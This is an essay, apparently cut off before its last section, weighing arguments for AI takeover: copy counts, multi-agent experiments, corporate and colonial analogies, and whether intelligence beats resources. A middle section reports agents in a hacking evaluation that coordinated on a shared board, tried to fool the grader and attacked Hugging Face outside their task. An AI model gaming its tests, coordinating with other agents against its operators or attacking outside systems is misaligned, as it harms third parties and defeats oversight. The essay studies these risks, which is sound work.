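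Humans accumulate knowledge as a species, but each person can absorb only a small fraction of it, and a finding in one field may go unnoticed for decades before anyone in another field sees its use. One participant in the discussion suggests that an AI with expert knowledge of every field at once would have no such delays. That seems the best candidate for a second threshold, like the one between humans and other animals. The AI would still depend on knowledge inherited from humans, at least at first. Another participant observes that a person who magically had today's training code and computing power in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet for the model to learn from. The person who started the discussion considers it an open question whether AI will cross such a threshold, and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it will.

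## Whether an AI system would itself be an organised group

Comparing an AI with Alice, von Neumann or Kasparov treats it as one mind, but a company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. The second premise of the takeover argument, that a system smarter than any person can match what organised humanity does, looks doubtful if the system is a lone genius but much more plausible if it is a workforce of copies.

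Grace partly accepts this, since she guesses that AI systems will coordinate better than people do. She thinks the amount of thinking they can do is an empirical question. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

### What copies have that colleagues lack

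One advantage is speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, a copy would do a year's work (2,000 hours) in 40 hours. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

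Copies also have identical skills. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, whereas a second copy of a model costs only the chips and electricity to run it. A team of fifty thousand copies of Irina Krush playing Kasparov would never have outvoted her best moves, but it would also have had no stronger player to consult.

Copies of an AI model can easily share what they learn. The research group Epoch AI argues in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that millions of systems that learned on the job and pooled the results would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Unlike the Greenland Inuit's skill at making kayaks, that knowledge needn't die with anyone, because a developer can store a model's weights in several places. But what a copy works out during a job isn't in the weights, so it disappears when the job ends unless somebody trains the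 model on it or the copy writes it down.

A model doesn't retire or leave for a competitor, so a company could keep one that was an excellent engineer for as long as it liked and use it in any number of departments. But each running copy has a limited budget and limited memory, so an organisation of copies would still need a way to pass unfinished work from one copy to another.

### Counting the copies

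The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing capacity divided by the capacity one copy needs. Karnofsky did this calculation for Cold Takes in 2022. He supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

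No developer has that much computing capacity yet. AI computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. On Epoch AI's assumptions about how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips, each H100 performs about 2.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so Karnofsky's developer would need around 130 million of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s.

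With real hardware, the calculation gives a smaller but still very large number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing power to run models. If each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed, that half, or 870,000 H100s, could run about two million copies continuously. The number falls to 200,000 if each copy needs 10^15 operations per second, which is Epoch AI's figure for a human brain.

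Nobody knows what a system that doesn't exist yet will cost to run, so it helps to start from existing models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. By this measure, it is equivalent to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

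At that time, Epoch AI thought OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100s to run models, which comes to roughly 15 workers per chip. Applying the same ratio to the newer hardware figures gives this:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, half its capacity, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 700,000 | 13 million | 540 million |
| Five leading AI developers, all capacity | 6.1 million | 5 million | 90 million | 3.8 billion |
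| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 million | 13 million | 230 million | 10 billion |

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to roughly triple during the year, which would raise the last row's middle estimate to about 700 million. The calculation is based on the computing GPT-5 needs per task, and newer models may need more or less.

These figures apply only to tasks that AI can already do. They also assume a fixed amount of thinking per task, although models often do better when they produce more tokens before answering. If the first system to surpass the best human experts needs a hundred times as many tokens per task, the estimate of 230 million workers falls to 2.3 million.

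OpenAI's chips already run products for around a billion people, so conspiring copies would have to divert capacity from customers without anyone noticing. Grace says only thinking directed at the AIs' own goals counts towards a takeover, and at first that might be a very small share of their thinking. The copies also run on other people's servers, which Karnofsky grants humans could switch off. He expects the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate, such as property a human ally rents for them.

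The same amount of computing power can run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the total thinking time of 50 million copies at human speed, but for some jobs the faster million would be far more useful.

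### Why a million workers don't finish a million times sooner

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks of work, and five of those weeks are steps that must happen one after another. With unlimited staff, the other 95 weeks shrink to almost nothing, but the project still takes five weeks. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *s* workers, they finish 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster than one worker would. With *p* at 95%, a thousand workers are 19.6 times faster than one, and a million are 20 times faster. With *p* at 50%, no number of workers can be more than twice as fast as one.

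Faster thinking can shorten work that extra copies can't. If the five remaining weeks are all thinking, copies that think 50 times faster finish in about 17 hours, but if the time is spent waiting for cells to grow, it still takes five weeks. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection to an argument that relies only on the number of copies, but a weaker one if the argument also relies on their speed.

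Workers also have to talk to one another. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 lines of communication and a thousand have 499,500. Thirteen million copies would have about 84 trillion. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because more people have to communicate. Human organisations cope by having most people talk mainly to a manager, which cuts the number of lines to about one per person. Copies could do the same, but each layer of managers would lose some detail when passing information on.

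Another problem is that copies tend to make the same mistakes, more so than ordinary colleagues do. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, then *N* agents are equivalent to *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, thirty agents are equivalent to about eight independent ones, a thousand to 9.9, and no number to more than ten.

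In one set of experiments, up to thirty copies of a model answered the same question, read one another's answers and revised their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies produced no more variety of answers than one. On mathematical word problems, thirty copies produced the equivalent of about six independent answers when each reviewed only its own work, and fewer than two when they read one another's. Most of the apparent benefit of debate came from reconsidering the question. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on what extra copies could add. Most of the models were small, so the exact numbers may not hold for the best ones.

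This matters when the copies need to judge whether a plan is sound, but much less when they divide up work, since clerks working on different files don't need different opinions. But shared weaknesses would also help an opponent, because a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

Whether copies of a model would share goals is harder to assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best few models, "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything. That is right if copies share goals about the world. But copies of one model can work for a buyer and a seller haggling over the same house. If training has taught each copy to do well at its own job, they will bargain as two human agents would. A takeover by copies requires a shared goal that they care about more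 than their separate tasks.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can keep taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, until it finishes a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. The teams took four forms: agents with a coordinator, equals that talked to one another, a mixture of these, and agents that worked separately without communicating. The table shows the worst and best results for teams relative to a single agent.

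| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computing | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well at financial analysis because one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see both, and used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded at a task more than 45% of the time.

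By one measure, mistakes multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but checking by a coordinator held the increase to about fourfold in other teams.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with twenty parts, some of which depended on others. As the law predicts, teams gained most when the parts were independent and almost nothing when most had to be done in order. On the sequential jobs, teams used nearly six times as many tokens to finish 1.13 times as fast.

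The researchers then let the agents divide up the work themselves. Teams worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, whereas the median team with assigned tasks had worked at 1.36 times that speed. Agents overwrote one another's files and started on parts before the groundwork was ready, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one benefit was that faster agents could pick up work that a slow one had not reached.

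Larger teams don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents up to a point and then fell, while the number of tokens used grew with the square of the team's size. Performance fell most on logic, where one model's accuracy dropped by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that fixed roles and a coordinator limit these drawbacks, as they do in human organisations.

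These are serious problems, but they don't refute the argument from numbers. An equal computing budget allows a fair comparison of ways to organise, but it deliberately removes the main advantage of having more workers. A developer with thirteen million digital workers has far more computing power than one agent does. A competent organisation also wouldn't use four agents to craft one object. It would assign one and give the others different work. The experiments do show that agents from 2025 and early 2026 were often bad at noticing which kind of job they had, especially when nobody organised them.

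### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself without anyone intending it to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and set up a shared message board.

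Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

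The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included the check, and the agents could simply have handed in their answers. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on fooling a check that apparently didn't exist. One would expect this sort of shared mistake from near-identical minds that read each other's messages.

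Their organisation was surprisingly elaborate. One agent took charge of much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder gave it a file of the research so far, and the new agent became the chief coordinator.

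Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

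Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the agents didn't leave the work to others, as people in large groups often do. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that agents could soon be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company and recruit newer models to it as the company hands those models more of its work. Some readers were less sure. One listed the ways a takeover might happen and thought most of them would be unavailable within six months. Another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that talking to one another and influencing the evaluator helped them do it.

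That simpler explanation is not very reassuring. The argument from numbers works only if copies would cooperate against their employers, and here hundreds of agents did so without a common employer telling them to and without any obvious desire for power. An awkward test was enough to give them a common goal. This case is evidence against the view that AI agents would be unable to organise themselves, or that each would look after only its own task.

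How well they organised is less clear. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, partly because a lone agent can't sacrifice itself and then use the result. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program, and METR found it hard to tell how much working together had helped or distracted them. They sometimes came into conflict. Turnover was also a weakness for this organisation of copies. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified, and activity dropped sharply. The next day, Hugging Face cut off their remaining access.

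The evidence also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes.

### Do corporations show that the argument proves too much?

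Large groups with superhuman abilities already exist, and they haven't taken over. Grace rewrites the case for AI takeover with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, since a firm that pursues only revenue may do a great deal of damage to get it. They can do things no individual could, such as design and build an airliner, and they seek money and influence. By the same logic, they should end human control of the future. Grace says corporations do cause real problems, but people don't generally consider those problems a threat to humanity's existence, and other organised groups keep them more or less under control.

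She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may be not smart enough or not coherent enough to take over. She answers that anyone who relies on such a difference has to include it in the argument for AI takeover and show that AI systems differ from corporations in that way.

The first reply seems the strongest. A company relies on employees to carry out anything unpleasant it does, and they can refuse, leak documents or go on strike. A plan to poison the atmosphere for profit would also harm them and their families, so it would meet resistance within the company. An organisation of AI copies lacks these restraints unless its developers build in something similar. The single refusal among hundreds of agents at Hugging Face suggests that they haven't yet done so reliably.

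The reply about intelligence is weaker, because a corporation is already far more capable than any person at the things it is organised to do. But it can't copy its best engineer into every post, and its important decisions must still pass through a few executives who can work only so many hours. Coherence is the hardest to judge. A corporation's departments compete, and its managers pursue their own careers. Copies of an AI may have fewer private interests, but the experiments with small teams show that they can hinder one another even when they have none.

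Even if these replies succeed, Grace's objection narrows the argument. The claim that a more capable agent with different goals will overpower people is too general, since corporations fit that description. The narrower claim is that an organisation will overpower people if it is much more capable than others, doesn't depend on human cooperation and acts coherently. An AI organisation that needs people to maintain its power stations and make its chips doesn't yet meet these conditions, however many copies it has.

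The East India Company weakens the objection, because it was a corporation that did take over. London merchants received its charter in 1600, and for a century and a half the company mainly traded. In 1757, its force of about 3,000, mostly Indian soldiers, defeated a far larger army at Plassey in Bengal. The company had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people, and it kept collecting them through a famine that killed at least a million. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India, directly or through allies.

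The British state eventually restrained the company. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773, after it had nearly gone bankrupt, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion that started among its own Indian troops. Such restraint was possible because the company consisted of people. Its directors lived under British law, and its soldiers could rebel. But that restraint came a century too late for Bengal. The company needed cooperation from only some of the people it ruled, and for a long time it could pay enough of them to keep the rest from resisting.

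The East India Company started with a few trading posts and ended up governing a subcontinent, and someone worried about AI can take this as proof that an organisation can grow that powerful. But the company's officers had no great advantage in intelligence over the people they conquered. They had money, credit, disciplined infantry and a navy, and they faced rulers whose bankers and generals were willing to change sides.

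## Whether greater intelligence beats greater resources

The third premise of the takeover argument is that a newly built AI would win through superior intelligence, even though it would start with no money, credit or ships. The East India Company was in the opposite position, with all of those resources but no superior intelligence.

Grace doubts this. She distinguishes two beliefs that people may be relying on, and she knows of no good reason to accept either. The first is that whoever controls more now will control a still larger share later, much as money earns interest. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain ground even against someone who starts with more of everything else.

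Greater intelligence can overcome almost any head start in resources if it makes its owner's resources grow fast enough. Suppose David has 100 times Charlotte's resources, and his grow by 5% a year. If Charlotte's intelligence lets hers grow by 10% a year, she needs 99 years to catch up. If she can double hers every year, she needs about seven years, or 21 if David starts with a million times as much. But David is unlikely to leave her alone for that long. He can tax her, refuse to trade with her or call the police. These measures are easiest at the beginning, when she has the least.

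### Intelligence, capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they propose talking about capability and power instead. A system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform, and its power is its ability to modify its environment. A program that can draft a flawless merger agreement has a capability, but it has no power over either company until somebody signs the agreement.

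"AI as Normal Technology" objects to diagrams that rank species by intelligence and show AI about to surpass humans. It argues that if the diagrams showed power instead, the dramatic rise would be within our own species, since knowledge and tools improved enormously while brains hardly changed. Modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

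Grace uses similar facts to argue that one clever AI would not be very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that AI is another tool, so an AI should be compared with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result, but they think few real tasks are like that. When a task requires superhuman speed, as running a nuclear reactor does, people build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

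Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Humans would lose control only if these systems also acquired power and used it against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs to keep it from gaining power.

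Their definition of power fits control over nature better than it fits defeating an opponent. A takeover is a contest, and a tool that both sides have may give neither of them any advantage. Machine guns were so decisive at the battle of Omdurman in 1898 because only the British side had them. Technology has given people more power over nature, but we can't infer from that history who would win a conflict between people and something else that can use the same technology.

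The main reply to their essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It borrows a joke from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that parodies the usual objections to superintelligence by using them to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One objection is that size has no single scale. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a human. The group thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignores that will make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

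This is a good answer to the complaint that "more intelligent than humans" has no meaning, but it doesn't connect intelligence with power. The pilot of a jumbo jet controls where it goes, even though the jet is much larger than the pilot.

A better objection is that people using AI may be able to keep up with an AI acting alone only by doing what their own AI tells them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, draws a parallel with chess. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Human players still added something to the team then. Today, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than play whatever the engine recommends. If the same thing happened in business or war, people would still have the authority to refuse their AI's advice, but it is unclear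 how often they could do so without falling behind.

Grace doubts that an AI agent would do much better on important decisions than a person with an equally good tool. Somebody who can multiply quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries than somebody who needs a calculator, because getting out a calculator isn't worth the trouble. They have no advantage when buying a house. By the same reasoning, an AI agent might be far better than a person with tools at a rapid negotiation or a cyberattack, but only slightly better at a year-long research project.

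Narayanan and Kapoor answered the AI Futures Project in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay. They say that Scott Alexander, a co-author of the project's reply, wrongly assumes they think biology has fixed the limits of human ability, when their point is that tools keep raising those limits. They also say that many of the limits on an AI's power, such as the need for regulatory approval, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

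That is true of self-improvement, but many of these outside limits are decisions made by other people, who can change their minds. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help the company that built it influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Whether the limits hold therefore depends on how much an AI can influence the people who enforce them.

### IQ, income and high office

Grace sees little sign that the cleverest people have a good deal of power, as we would expect if intelligence reliably led to it. She points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and cites an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence.

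That range matches a 2007 study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who followed 7,403 Americans born around 1960. Each IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 of extra income a year, or $6,060 to $18,480 for 30 points. Wealth is closer than income to what a would-be conqueror needs, but Zagorsky found no clear relationship between wealth and IQ after controlling for other factors. Such controls can hide part of the effect, though. If clever people earn more partly because they stay at school longer, comparing people with the same schooling leaves that part out.

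Sweden has much better data on people at the top, because for decades it tested nearly every man for military service at about the age of 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 became chief executives. The tests measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed each conscript to judge traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The army also measured their height.

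The typical head of a large company (one with assets above $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the population on the intelligence tests. That is an IQ of about 114, which is bright but not unusual at a university. About 220,000 men in the sample scored higher on intelligence than he did. He scored higher than 92% of the population in the interview and was taller than 74%. When the researchers calculated how much each trait contributed to a man's chances of becoming a chief executive, the interview score accounted for 58%, intelligence for 31% and height for 12%. By their calculation, one extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

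The heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the general population, but Adams and colleagues could attribute only a tenth of this premium to the three traits together. They also found more than 100 times as many men in lower management with a better combination of traits than the typical large-company chief executive. They conclude that these traits may be necessary but are not sufficient for reaching the top.

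Politics looks broadly similar. *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan et al., 2017) studied Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators, using data on competence and social background for the whole population. On average, the politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. This held after controlling for family background, so the difference isn't only due to clever families having good connections. Grace describes the curve for elected representatives as slightly shifted, not radically different. Intelligence helps people win elections, but parliaments don't consist of the cleverest people in the country.

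The obvious objection to all these figures is that they compare only humans. If the differences in intelligence between people are small next to the gap between people and a superintelligence, other advantages will decide which people succeed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even small intellectual advantages can produce large practical ones and compound quickly, and that an AI's advantages look far from small.

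Grace replies that the human range isn't particularly narrow. She uses Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while an amateur is, at a rough guess, 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about forty years to cross the human range.

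This shows that people differ a lot, at least at chess, but neither it nor the Swedish data show what happens above the human range. Extrapolating Zagorsky's higher figure to Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 gives an extra income of $3.9 million a year, which is less than many footballers earn. That figure isn't credible, but the assumption that the effect of intelligence suddenly becomes overwhelming just above the best human is also an extrapolation without data to support it.

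In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations, as some people define it, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, he says, physicists should be running the world, but they aren't. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He sees little reason to expect that training AI on tasks such as coding will teach it to gain authority and trust, although he grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a powerful politician has.

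Readers pointed out that this doesn't make intelligence a weak influence. One on Dwarkesh's blog asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and suggested that charisma, risk tolerance and desire for power matter as well. That fits the Swedish results. An AI could also have those other qualities, since nothing limits a machine to being good at physics.

Patel adds that intelligence seems to matter more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel relies partly on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a nation's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. Critics dispute much of the data on national IQs, and rich countries also have better schools, which raise test scores. Trevithick's case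 doesn't depend on that data, however. Most of the benefit of his intelligence went to other people, many of them mine owners and shareholders. An AI that works for a company is in much the same position, because the company keeps the money.

### Scientists and the leaders they served

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, makes a similar argument about the Second World War. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes. Yet none of them gained much political power, and their work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman. Lee says this was because only governments had the resources to put the scientists' ideas to use, which required enriching uranium and intercepting messages.

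One might object that Fermi and Turing weren't seeking power. They wanted the Allies to win, so their example doesn't show what would happen if a brilliant subordinate had different goals.

Szilard did have other plans by the summer of 1945. He wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had refused published terms of surrender, and 69 other scientists on the project signed it. The army kept it from reaching the president before the bombs fell. Szilard had been among the first people to see how a nuclear chain reaction might work, but he couldn't get a petition to the president in time. He was using legitimate means, though, and a less scrupulous man might have done something more effective.

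Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. Fuchs had almost no money and commanded nobody. He was a very good physicist, but so were many of the people around him. He was able to change the balance of power between two countries because his employers trusted him with their secrets and another government wanted them. An AI inside a laboratory or a defence ministry might not need resources of its own either.

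### Chess without a knight

Lee also thinks chess has misled people about intelligence. Chess players start with equal forces, so even a small difference in skill can decide the game, but a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it was trying to defeat. He adds that a person can avoid losing to a chess engine by consulting a copy of the same engine, which raises the question of whether humanity's defenders would have their own AI.

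It is possible to play chess from an unequal start, however, and people have tried it against computers. The usual way to predict a result between players who start equal is the Elo formula. If your rating is *A* and your opponent's is *B*, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Chess players with equal ratings expect half a point each per game. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. The best human players have ratings around 2,800, and the best engines have ratings around 3,600 on lists that compare engines with one another. If the two scales were the same, this 800-point lead would give an engine an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−2)), or 0.99, against the world's best human.

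In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess engines of the time, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon won five and lost one. By the Elo formula, a player who scores one point in six is about 280 points weaker than the opponent. Smerdon was rated about 2,500, so Komodo played like a human master rated around 2,200. Its normal rating was around 3,400, so the missing knight lowered its strength by roughly 1,200 points. Six games are a tiny sample, but the result favoured the side with more resources.

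The chess engine Komodo chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would find the best reply, which works poorly when the engine starts a piece down and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. In 2024, developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, put a version online that they had trained to play without a knight, and it has beaten many grandmasters in fast games. They later released a version that plays without a queen, the most powerful piece. Strong grandmasters usually beat it, but it wins many fast games against ordinary club players. People do better against both versions when they have more time to think.

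Greater skill can overcome a serious shortage of resources, and learning how to play from behind makes a big difference. But a chess engine playing without its queen would lose against perfect play. It wins only because people make mistakes, and it has to create positions in which they will. Players who are ahead are usually advised to trade pieces whenever possible, because a simpler position offers fewer chances to go wrong. An extra knight is also worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, who will probably lose it within a few moves. Likewise, the protection people get from owning nearly everything depends on how competently they use it.

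Politics differs from chess in ways that could help either humans or a superintelligent AI. Governments can switch off their opponent or change the rules, which a losing chess player can't do. But people facing a patient AI might not realise they were in a contest until it had overcome most of its disadvantage, whereas a chess player always knows that a game is going on and who the opponent is. Unlike chess pieces, people can also change sides, and some of history's most lopsided conquests depended on people who did.

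### Small forces that conquered large societies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small groups have conquered large societies within a few years, with real but not enormous advantages in technology and experience. He suggested that since a few hundred Spaniards could do this, an AI might not need to be godlike to do it either.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a little over two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who ruled perhaps ten million people. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, each with one to two thousand men. The two ports helped Portugal dominate trade in the Indian Ocean.

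Historians have long objected that these figures leave out most of the people who fought. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes the large indigenous armies that fought beside the Spaniards but are missing from the popular version of the story. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. Cortés returned the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations.

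Pizarro was lucky in a similar way. An epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Many of the empire's subject peoples sided with the Spaniards against him and his successors.

Kokotajlo includes Afonso because disease can't explain the Portuguese victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Afonso also had local help. A Hindu privateer named Timoji urged him to attack Goa, whose Muslim ruler had recently died, and some of Malacca's foreign merchants helped him there. His conquests were more limited than the Spanish ones. He took harbours but left the great inland kingdoms alone, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

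We also can't infer from the successes how often such attempts work. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects historical precedents for a takeover by superintelligence, and such a collection will naturally favour the invaders who won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, hoping to find another Mexico, but only four of them survived.

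None of these commanders was obviously cleverer than the rulers he fought, so they are poor examples of intelligence defeating resources. They do show that a force with few resources can sometimes use other people's. Cortés could defeat the Aztecs with a small force of his own because he found their enemies, such as the Tlaxcalans, offered them something they wanted and survived until the alliance was ready. An AI that could hold private conversations with millions of people at once would be very well placed to find similar allies, but it would need something to offer them and a way to earn their trust.

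Ships also kept bringing the Spaniards more men, horses and gunpowder from overseas, and some of Cortés's best reinforcements were soldiers whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. An AI acting without its developer's knowledge has no such outside support. It has to get every additional computer from the society it is trying to conquer, by purchase, theft or gift.

### Property, rights and trust

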